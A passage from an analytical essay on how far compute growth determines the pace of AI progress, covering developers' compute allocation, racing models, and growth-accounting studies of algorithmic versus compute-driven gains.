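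| Anthropic's spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, but the share of compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from at most 44 per cent to at most 27 per cent. Anthropic said demand exceeded its available compute, and each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost $7. It could probably have earned more in the short run by selling some of the compute its researchers used.

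How Anthropic divided its spending still mattered less than the total. Its spending on training, research and internal use rose 4.9-fold. If that category had kept its 2025 share of total spending, it would have risen 3.8-fold, as the total did. The larger share added about 29 per cent to that, the equivalent of three months of supply growth. These figures are in dollars and include routine internal work, so they only roughly measure research compute.

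### Models in which the research share is a choice

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published several models that treat the division of compute as a decision. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a developer's compute into three shares:

i + x + s = 1

Here i goes to customers, x to capability research and s to safety research. Capability F runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

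dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

where K is the developer's total compute and φ(F) measures how productive research becomes as AI systems improve. Gan sets ε to one half, so four times the research compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. K doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

In Gan's scenario, a developer that gives half its compute to capability research goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. For any other constant share x, the time T in months follows from

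e^(γT) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (e^(18γ) − 1)

with γ = (ln 2)/12.

| Share of compute for capability research | Time from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14.6 months |
| 50% | 18 months |
| 25% | 22 months |
| 5% | 33 months |
| 0.06% | 69 months |

Nearly doubling the share of compute spent on research saves less than four months, while cutting it almost to nothing adds more than four years. A developer that already does a lot of research can therefore slow down a great deal by reallocating compute, but can't speed up much. In this scenario, compute mainly bounds the pace of progress, and the research share determines how far below that bound the pace stays.

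The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed using this freedom to slow AI down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists the group's options, which include pausing capability research and reserving minimum shares of compute for other uses. In the group's example, at least 70 per cent of compute goes to customers and 25 per cent to published safety research. This leaves 5 per cent for capability research, which would stretch the 18 months to about 33 by Gan's formula.

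Growing compute makes a delay easier to reverse. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow the original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of the half it would have needed a year earlier. If it only follows that path, it stays a year behind at every step, but it could use the extra compute to catch up.

The exact numbers are weak evidence because Gan assumes the growth of compute, the 18-month starting point and the value of ε. The models also cover only part of the view that spending and allocation decisions set the pace, since they leave out developers' choices about how many chips to order.

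### How much freedom competition leaves

A choice explains little about the pace if every competitor would make it the same way. Gan's racing model shows how competitors could all end up making the same choice. Three developers compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it. Faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Each developer counts only its own share of the losses from that added risk, but keeps the whole benefit of being early.

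Each developer then gives half its compute to capability research, and all three finish in 18 months. If they all followed a rule that maximised their joint payoff, that share would fall to 0.06 per cent and the time would rise to 69 months. If only one developer adopts the lower share, its competitors slow down only partly, so the industry gets much less of the reduction in risk. The three developers can therefore change the pace far more together than any of them can alone.

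For the same reason, Gan expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in the model each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

This explains how competition could remove choice, but it isn't evidence that it has. Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose a 50 per cent research share, so the model can't independently explain why real companies do so much research. The size of its effects also depends on a disputed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from the AI Futures Project's example. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition produces the assumed share. The developers in the model also don't consider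 revenue from customers, which is an obvious reason to do less research.

Governments may have limited freedom for a similar reason. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country six months behind the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it can copy less as the gap closes. If both countries pause but keep adding chips, the catch-up time falls to less than six months after two years, so each has less time to respond if the other secretly resumes. These numbers are also illustrative, but the mechanism requires only that compute keeps accumulating during the pause.

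Companies have chosen differently, with Anthropic ordering less compute than OpenAI and xAI renting an entire data centre to a competitor. Yet these choices shifted the timing of compute by months or moved it from one developer to another, while OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their spending at least threefold a year. Anthropic's later purchases at high prices also suggest that buying too little compute puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. The company's commitments now approach $900 billion and run until 2045, which will restrict its future choices.

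The record therefore supports determinism about the general direction more than about how compute is divided at any moment. But a rule that bound every developer could change the competition between them, which is not a physical limit like the capacity of a chip factory. Heilbroner tied the power of technology to the weakness of the institutions that might control it, so on his account too, the pace could depend much more on decisions if governments agreed on such a rule and could enforce it.

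## How much of past progress compute accounts for

Past gains offer another test of these views, because researchers can try to work out how much of each gain came from compute and how much from everything else. Economists call this growth accounting. They developed it to divide the growth of a country's output between machines, labour and a leftover, which they usually attribute to better technology. A simple version for AI is

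S = a + k × log10(C) + e

where S is a system's performance, C its compute, k the gain from ten times more compute, and a a constant. Analysts estimate a and k by regression, which finds the line that best fits the data as a whole. The leftover e is the distance between a system's actual performance and that line. Some analysts interpret it as better algorithms, others as a developer's skill or as noise.

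### Why the leftover is not a direct measure of ideas

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and it scores 40 points on a test. The developer's next model uses 10^26 FLOP and a better training method, and scores 70. The table shows what each method would score with each amount of compute.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 50 |
| New method | 45 | 70 |

An analyst sees only the scores of 40 and 70, because the developer never trained the other two models. The extra compute accounts for 10 of the 30 points gained if its effect is measured with the old method, and 25 if it is measured with the new one, so the gain left for the new method is either 20 points or 5.

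Many studies deal with this by calculating Shapley values, which average each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. Here compute gets 17.5 points and the method 12.5. But 15 of the 30 points required both changes, and the calculation splits those 15 equally between them.

Researchers can sometimes compare the effects of software and hardware by running new software on old hardware and old software on new hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test of SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999-era hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, so better software had helped about as much as better hardware. Doing this for the largest language models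 would require paying for training runs that have no other use.

The share of progress left over after accounting for compute also includes every influence that the analyst didn't measure. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) covers consulting, data analysis and management tasks that people did with the help of language models. It attributes 56 per cent of the time saved by newer models to training compute and labels the other 44 per cent algorithmic progress. But some of that 44 per cent comes from people getting better at using the models, rather than from better models.

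The choice of test can change the result too. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to 60 per cent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88 per cent halved in about 20 days.

### Computing power in five fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) applies growth accounting to chess, Go, weather prediction, oil exploration and protein folding, comparing performance in each field with the logarithm of computing power. R² is the share of the variation in performance that the fitted line explains. The last column repeats the calculation for changes from one observation to the next.

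| Field and measure | Data points | Gain from 10 times the computing power | R² | R² for changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating of playing strength | 31 | 242 points | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Go, Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Weather, error in 3-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Oil, success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 33 | 43 percentage points | 0.85 | 0.18 |
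| Protein folding, match with the real structure out of 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for half or more of the improvement in all five fields. Each equal gain in performance required multiplying computing power again, so steady progress depended on exponential growth in it.

The data are much better for some fields than for others. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers and found usable figures on compute for only five systems. For oil, they used only BP, after excluding three other companies that had too little data or unreliable data. They also removed the time trend from BP's success rate, so the 85 per cent refers only to the variation that remained. For chess, they measured computing power in positions examined per second, which a programmer can increase by writing faster code, so some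 of the gain they attribute to computing power may come from better software.

Thompson and colleagues base their case that computing power caused the improvement mainly on experiments by engineers. The US weather agency NOAA, for example, can run a forecast for two hours instead of one to test whether doubling the computing power makes it more accurate. This is close to a proper intervention, so it is good evidence that computing power improves forecasts. It doesn't show that computing power produced 94 per cent of the improvement since the 1970s, because forecasters also changed their methods. Thompson and colleagues credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", so their figures can't be used to separate the two.

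The last column of the table shows whether larger increases in computing power went with larger improvements, which guards against a misleading correlation between two rising trends. The relationship was very weak for chess, where the estimated gain from ten times more computing power fell from 242 points to 93 and R² fell to 0.03. For weather, only the 3-day forecasts still showed a statistically significant effect. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is strict, since programmers need time to make full use of new hardware.

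Go is the most informative case. The gain from ten times more computing power stayed almost the same, at 209 points, but computing power explained only a quarter of the variation in strength between programs.

Chess shows how a high R² can hide the importance of methods. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power. The regression can't detect that better software could have achieved this on existing hardware, because nobody had written such a program in 1994.

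### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which came before their work on the Epoch Capabilities Index, covers 231 language models. They measured performance as the loss on standard collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia. Their main equation was

L = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the time in years. A, B, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. The rates p and q describe how quickly better algorithms let developers get the same result with fewer parameters and less text.

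The equation doesn't measure algorithms directly, so any steady improvement over time that more parameters and text don't explain counts as algorithmic progress, including improvement from cleaner training data.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply that better algorithms helped as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. (The study is sometimes cited with other figures: Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the period as 2012 to 2023 and the growth in compute as seven orders of magnitude.)

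Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute contributed about 58 per cent of it.

Compute's share of past progress is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months implies a gain from algorithms of about 190-fold, and one of 4.5 months implies about 17 million-fold. Compute's share would then be between 45 and 73 per cent.

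Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement in the models' predictions, and attribute 60 to 95 per cent of it to larger models and more data. The share depends on which models they compare. It is 81 per cent when GPT-3 is compared with a 2012 network, but 93 per cent when it is compared with a 2018 model. The second comparison starts after the arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so it leaves out one of the largest improvements in algorithms.

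They call their extrapolation naive, and no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Experiments on small models have reproduced only a small part of the extrapolated gain. Researchers also tended to introduce better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

### How developers' choices can bias the estimate

Another problem is that the equation assumes all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year (Whitfill, 2025, *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*). In reality, some developers have better algorithms than others, and developers probably choose how much data and compute to use after testing their algorithms in small experiments.

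This can bias the result in either direction. A developer with excellent algorithms may not need a large training run to beat its competitors. The data will then contain small models that perform well for their size, so the regression will underestimate the benefit of scale and overestimate algorithmic progress. But if the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the regression will attribute some of the gains from algorithms to scale.

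Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates, and set the true rate of algorithmic progress at 45 per cent a year. The regression gave 16.5 per cent when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of algorithms was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on his assumption about how much developers' algorithms differ.

Whitfill also roughly estimates the actual bias. In controlled experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent β is about 0.37, roughly nine times Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 0.04. The rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so their rate would be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

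Gundlach and colleagues say this could reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. But a ninefold error in the yearly rate changes the accumulated gain by far more than that. Dividing the 22,000-fold total gain by nine leaves about 2,400-fold, while dividing the growth rate by nine leaves a total gain of only about threefold.

A threefold gain is hard to believe. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The time therefore halved about every nine months, which is close to Ho and colleagues' original rate. At a ninth of that rate, it would have halved only about once in those seven years. This suggests that selection bias is much smaller than ninefold, but it doesn't confirm the 22,000-fold figure for larger models, because GPT-2 is a small, old model and a popular target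 for engineers.

### Language models from 2022 to 2025

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divide the leftover into several parts. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their equation is

ln(y / (1−y)) = b + k × log10(C) + period + developer + e

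where y is the share of questions a model gets right after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It keeps rising as scores approach 100 per cent, so progress near the top of the test still counts. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures lasting differences between companies, and e is specific to each model.

Across 809 models, training compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in performance. Differences between developers explain 14 to 18 per cent, and nearly half the variation is specific to individual models. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and distillation from larger models among a developer's advantages, so distillation may account for some of the difference in efficiency.

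Compute matters much more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 per cent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Their summary gives these figures as 80 to 90 per cent. Each is a share of one model's performance, whereas the table breaks down the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

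| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between the developers | +0.3 |
| Differences specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the other terms predict. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, while shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

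This result depends on k, the improvement from ten times more compute. Mertens and colleagues use 0.79, their estimate for all models, but they estimate only 0.47 for the larger models from major developers. At 0.47, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or roughly two thirds of the improvement.

GPT-4.5's compute is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published it. For models with unpublished compute, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these models, compute remained the largest source of improvement.

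The study by Mertens and colleagues leaves out ten reasoning models because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. Adding them made progress among the best models less dependent on training compute, although compute was still the largest source of that progress. The data also end in March 2025, before the release of GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute. The 80 to 90 per cent figure therefore describes a period when developers improved their best models mainly by making training runs larger, and it may not apply to the years since.

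### From explaining differences to determining the pace

A high R² doesn't mean that compute determines the pace of progress, because R² depends partly on how much compute varies within the data. If every developer had used the same amount of compute in 2025, it would explain none of the differences between that year's models, even if growth in compute had produced every gain since 2022. In the data Mertens and colleagues collected, the 95th percentile of training compute is 1,321 times the 5th, a range wide enough that compute can explain much of the difference between models.

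Comparing a large and a small model from the same month can show how much a larger training run helps, but not how quickly methods will improve.

Because the same budgets pay for chips and researchers, a regression can also overstate compute's effect. Suppose a richer developer's extra chips raise its score by 5 points and its better staff raise it by 3. A regression that includes only compute would attribute all 8 points to compute, but a restriction that removed those chips would lower the score by only 5. The developer term in Mertens and colleagues' equation corrects for a company's lasting advantages, but not for the effect of a company giving its best staff and data to its largest models.

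The share credited to compute could also be too low. None of the three studies measures the compute used for experiments, so gains from methods that researchers found with extra chips are included in the leftover progress not credited to compute. The share can therefore overstate the effect of larger training runs and still understate the total effect of compute.

None of these studies tests whether compute is necessary, since every system in the data used compute. They also don't establish that compute sets a ceiling on performance. A regression line describes typical performance, whereas a ceiling would have to lie above the best performance possible at each level of compute. The modern chess program on a 1994 computer shows how far actual systems can fall short of what their hardware allows.

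All three studies support a weak form of the proportionality claim, in which more compute brings a fairly predictable gain. The evidence from Thompson and colleagues is strongest for weather prediction, where engineers tested the effect directly. Mertens and colleagues provide good evidence for non-reasoning language models, at least for larger training runs. The evidence from Ho and colleagues is weaker because it is so uncertain how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms.

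Ho and colleagues' central figures imply that if physical compute had grown at half its actual rate on a logarithmic scale, while algorithms improved as before, effective compute would have grown about 29 per cent more slowly. The slowdown would have been 50 per cent if growth in effective compute were strictly proportional to growth in physical compute. It would also have been larger than 29 per cent if better algorithms depended on more compute.

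The fixed-path claim fits the evidence least well, because it requires compute to predict capability to within about six months of progress. In chess, predictions of a program's rating from its computing power were typically off by 180 points, despite an R² of 0.88. Programs improved by about 38 points a year on average, so that error equals nearly five years of progress. The error in Go also equals nearly five years.

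AI progress is faster, so an error of the same size would correspond to less time. But the unexplained difference between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 equals a 44-fold difference in compute, or more than two and a half years of growth at the usual rate of fourfold a year. Errors in the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute could account for part of this gap, but they would have to be very large to reduce it to six months or less.

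## Whether better algorithms arrive without more compute

Growth accounting treats gains that larger training runs don't explain as the result of better algorithms, but these gains may also depend on compute. A method may bring its full benefit only in large training runs, or researchers may need large experiments to discover it. In either case, part of the gain attributed to algorithms would disappear if compute stopped growing, so compute would matter more than growth accounting shows.

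### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given performance. Earlier studies usually treated it as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues, a group based mainly at MIT, make it a function of scale, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with

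C / f(C)

When f is the same at every scale, a method that halves the compute needed for a small training run also halves it for a huge one. When an improvement depends on scale, f changes with C, so the method might save two thirds of the compute in a small run and 99 per cent in a large one.

Scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one. Then

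f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is constant. If b is larger than a, the gain grows as developers add compute, even if nobody improves the method further.

### Experiments on small models

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, which replace one part of a modern system with an older version to see how much the newer part contributes. They measured how much compute each version of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

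| Newer method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

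The changes saved less compute together than their separate estimates predict. The estimates for changes made to the transformer since 2017 multiply to a gain of 3.55, but a transformer with all of them needed only 1.33 times less compute than one with none. Adding the switch from the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network to the transformer raises the product to 21.7 and the measured gain to 7.9. A likely reason is that modern parts are designed to work together. An old part can hurt performance more in a modern system than it did in its original one, so ablations exaggerate the value of its replacement.

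The total rises to about 76-fold after adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred from historical models.

The second set of experiments tested whether scale could explain the gap. The researchers trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, then fitted a scaling law to the best results of each type. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. (The second figure probably comes from the fitted line, which puts that loss at several times the roughly 10^17 FLOP that training the largest LSTM would have taken.)

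The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. By the formula above, the transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.28, about doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so those improvements seem to help by about the same factor at every scale in the experiment.

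### Extending the results to large models

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide training compute between a larger model and more text. In an influential 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on size. With 100 times more compute, a developer would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that size and text should grow about equally, so each would increase about tenfold in this example. The two approaches perform similarly in the range Kaplan's group tested, but the older one wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

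The researchers combined these results to estimate the total gain for a compute level of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use for 2023. The last column gives each source's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
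| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The 3,360-fold gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and the gap could reflect better data, untested methods or errors in the extrapolation. An earlier version of the study extrapolated further, to about 10^23 FLOP, and found a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

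Part of the 88 per cent would have remained without more compute, because transformers also beat LSTMs in small runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from all these methods might be about 20-fold, which on a logarithmic scale is a little over a third of the gain at the 2023 level. The rest of that gain required both the new methods and the larger runs, so crediting it to algorithms alone understates the role of compute.

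These figures increase the effect that growth accounting attributes to a slowdown in compute. Suppose physical compute had grown a thousandfold between 2014 and 2023 instead of about a million-fold, while researchers made the same inventions at the same times. The 2023 level would have been near 10^19 FLOP, where the fitted formulas give a gain from algorithms of roughly 300-fold. Effective compute would then have grown about 42 per cent more slowly on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 31 per cent if the gain had been 3,360-fold at every scale. If growth in effective compute were strictly proportional to growth in physical compute, it would have been 50 per cent slower. Scale dependence therefore closes a little over half of the gap between 31 and 50 per cent, even though the calculation assumes that inventions do not depend on experimental compute.

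### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The calculation extends results from runs of around 10^17 FLOP by about five orders of magnitude. The fitted lines match the data closely, with R² of at least 0.98, but a small error in a slope becomes a large error when the line is extended that far. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, while holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still provide most of the gain across that range, so their importance is better supported than the total.

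An unfair comparison between transformers and LSTMs would be harder to detect. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while few have studied how LSTMs scale. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the step size for both designs, but better settings could still make the LSTM improve faster with compute and shrink the transformer's advantage. As a partial check, their extrapolation gives a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels, close to the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to the switch from LSTMs to transformers using historical models.

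The Chinchilla figure comes from a calculation rather than an experiment. It assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recommendation until 2022, although nobody knows how many did.

Some of the gains that the study treats as constant may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which mixture-of-experts models gain more as compute grows. The gain is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP in the other, compared with twofold in the reconstruction. The benefit of filtering training data may instead shrink with scale. In another study Forethought cites, filtering helps small runs but becomes harmful with enough compute.

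The experiments cover only pre-training and methods introduced by 2023, so they omit the reasoning methods that coincided with the acceleration since 2024. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale too, because a model must solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, and small models stop improving sooner. But no one has measured how the gain from it changes with compute. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms.

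### Why the measured rate depends on the baseline

If a method's advantage grows with compute, algorithmic progress can appear to continue after developers stop inventing new methods. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept building the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer, only larger each year, its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63 per cent a year. Its gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at twofold, assuming that this gain doesn't depend on scale. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline.

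Both measurements are correct. The LSTM comparison shows how much more compute a developer would need today if it had never adopted the transformer. The comparison with an ordinary transformer shows whether developers have found anything better than what they already use. The second comparison is more useful for forecasting progress after compute stops growing.

Using the study's earlier figures, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 when compute followed its historical path, but only about every 13 months at a fixed scale of 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the progress at the fixed scale came from the switch to transformers. Without another invention of that size, it would be much slower still.

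Scale dependence also makes effective compute harder to use, because that measure treats physical compute and algorithmic efficiency as independent. If efficiency rises with compute, a forecaster who assumes algorithms improve at a fixed yearly rate will overestimate progress when compute growth slows.

### Whether researchers would find other methods

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple equations for capability. A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. The usual assumption is

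capability = A × T

In an extreme version of scale dependence,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where better algorithms help only up to the level that compute can support. The units are arbitrary.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability = A × T | Capability = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

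The equations agree in the first two rows, where doubling the quality of algorithms doubles capability. In the third row, algorithms become ten times better while compute stays at 10. Capability rises tenfold under the first equation and not at all under the second. Once compute reaches 100, capability rises a hundredfold under the second equation, because developers can use both the better algorithms and the additional compute.

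The truth probably lies between the two equations. If the second were right, capability could never exceed T² with compute fixed at T, so automating AI research would bring only a limited gain until developers had enough chips to use the results. The experiments on small models don't support such a hard limit, because a transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a scale far below that of any leading model.

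Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Economists call it directed technical change when what people invent depends on what is cheap or plentiful. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have little reason to look for methods that work only in much larger runs, and no way to test them. They might instead find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

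On this account, progress measured at small scales was slow because developers put little effort into small runs, not because little improvement was possible. Both explanations predict the same history, so the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues can't show which is right. If compute stopped growing, however, progress would eventually stop under the second equation, whereas under directed technical change it would continue with different methods, perhaps after a delay while researchers changed direction.

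The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. This is some evidence for directed technical change, because many engineers were working on that small target. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the fall. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.33-fold gain in the ablations, because it measures time instead of FLOP and can include faster code and better data. GPT-2 is also much larger than the models in those experiments. The result still suggests that directed effort can produce large savings without larger training runs. It doesn't show that researchers could keep raising the best models' capability on a fixed stock of chips, since matching an old result in less time is a different task.

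### Compute needed to discover a method

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, argues that the most important methods have worked best at large scale and have also required large experiments to discover. A method can work best at large scale without needing a large experiment to discover it. He calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at small scale, and compute-independent if it helps at every scale.

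For the preprint *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. The team estimated from published work that compute-dependent advances, chiefly the transformer, could give gains of 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale. Josephson concludes that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances, so a shortage of chips would slow the discovery of such advances. The preprint recommends that researchers start with small experiments when they expect a method to be compute-independent, but warns that small tests can miss the benefits of compute-dependent methods.

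A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* disputes the conclusion about discovery, noting that the papers that introduced the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention used around 10^19 FLOP. That is about an hour's work for one H100 and about seven orders of magnitude less than a leading training run in 2025. The commenter also notes that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method the team tested. It is meant to save memory when a finished model runs, but the team measured its effect on training loss, so the lack of improvement in that test is weak evidence about whether its real benefit depends on scale.

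In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s.

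A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers didn't have to train a model to check that it still worked. Some still required many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many processors, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

These figures cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier research each paper built on, and much of the later work that confirmed a method at large scale. Methods that leading companies keep secret may also have taken more compute to find. Barnett's estimates are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because smaller experiments might have been enough.

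Among innovations that required a meaningful amount of compute, the amount used has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a limit that would have allowed most past discoveries could then prevent many new ones. But part of the growth probably occurred because researchers had more hardware and ran larger experiments. The growth was also slower than that of the largest training runs, whose compute grew roughly fourfold a year. Barnett thinks scarcity could push researchers towards ideas that need less compute to test, which would fit the explanation based on directed technical change.

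The transformer is the clearest example of an algorithm that took much less compute to discover than to use to full advantage. Researchers needed eight chips to discover it, but most of its estimated advantage appeared only when developers trained much larger models. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, researchers would still have had the transformer but would have gained much less from it.

Whether small experiments are enough for future discoveries depends on how well researchers can predict a method's results at larger scale. If its advantage grows smoothly with scale, they can test it at several small sizes and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less. Prediction is harder when a method has no benefit at small scale, and researchers may abandon it before the advantage appears. Josephson thinks developers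 solve this with medium-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are small for a leading company but need more chips than most academic researchers can get.

Larger experiments can also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought suggests that even a badly built transformer might be about 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2026. Researchers could hardly miss such a gain, but they could easily mistake a twofold gain in a small experiment for better tuning. On this view, growing compute lets researchers run more experiments and reduces the skill they need to interpret them.

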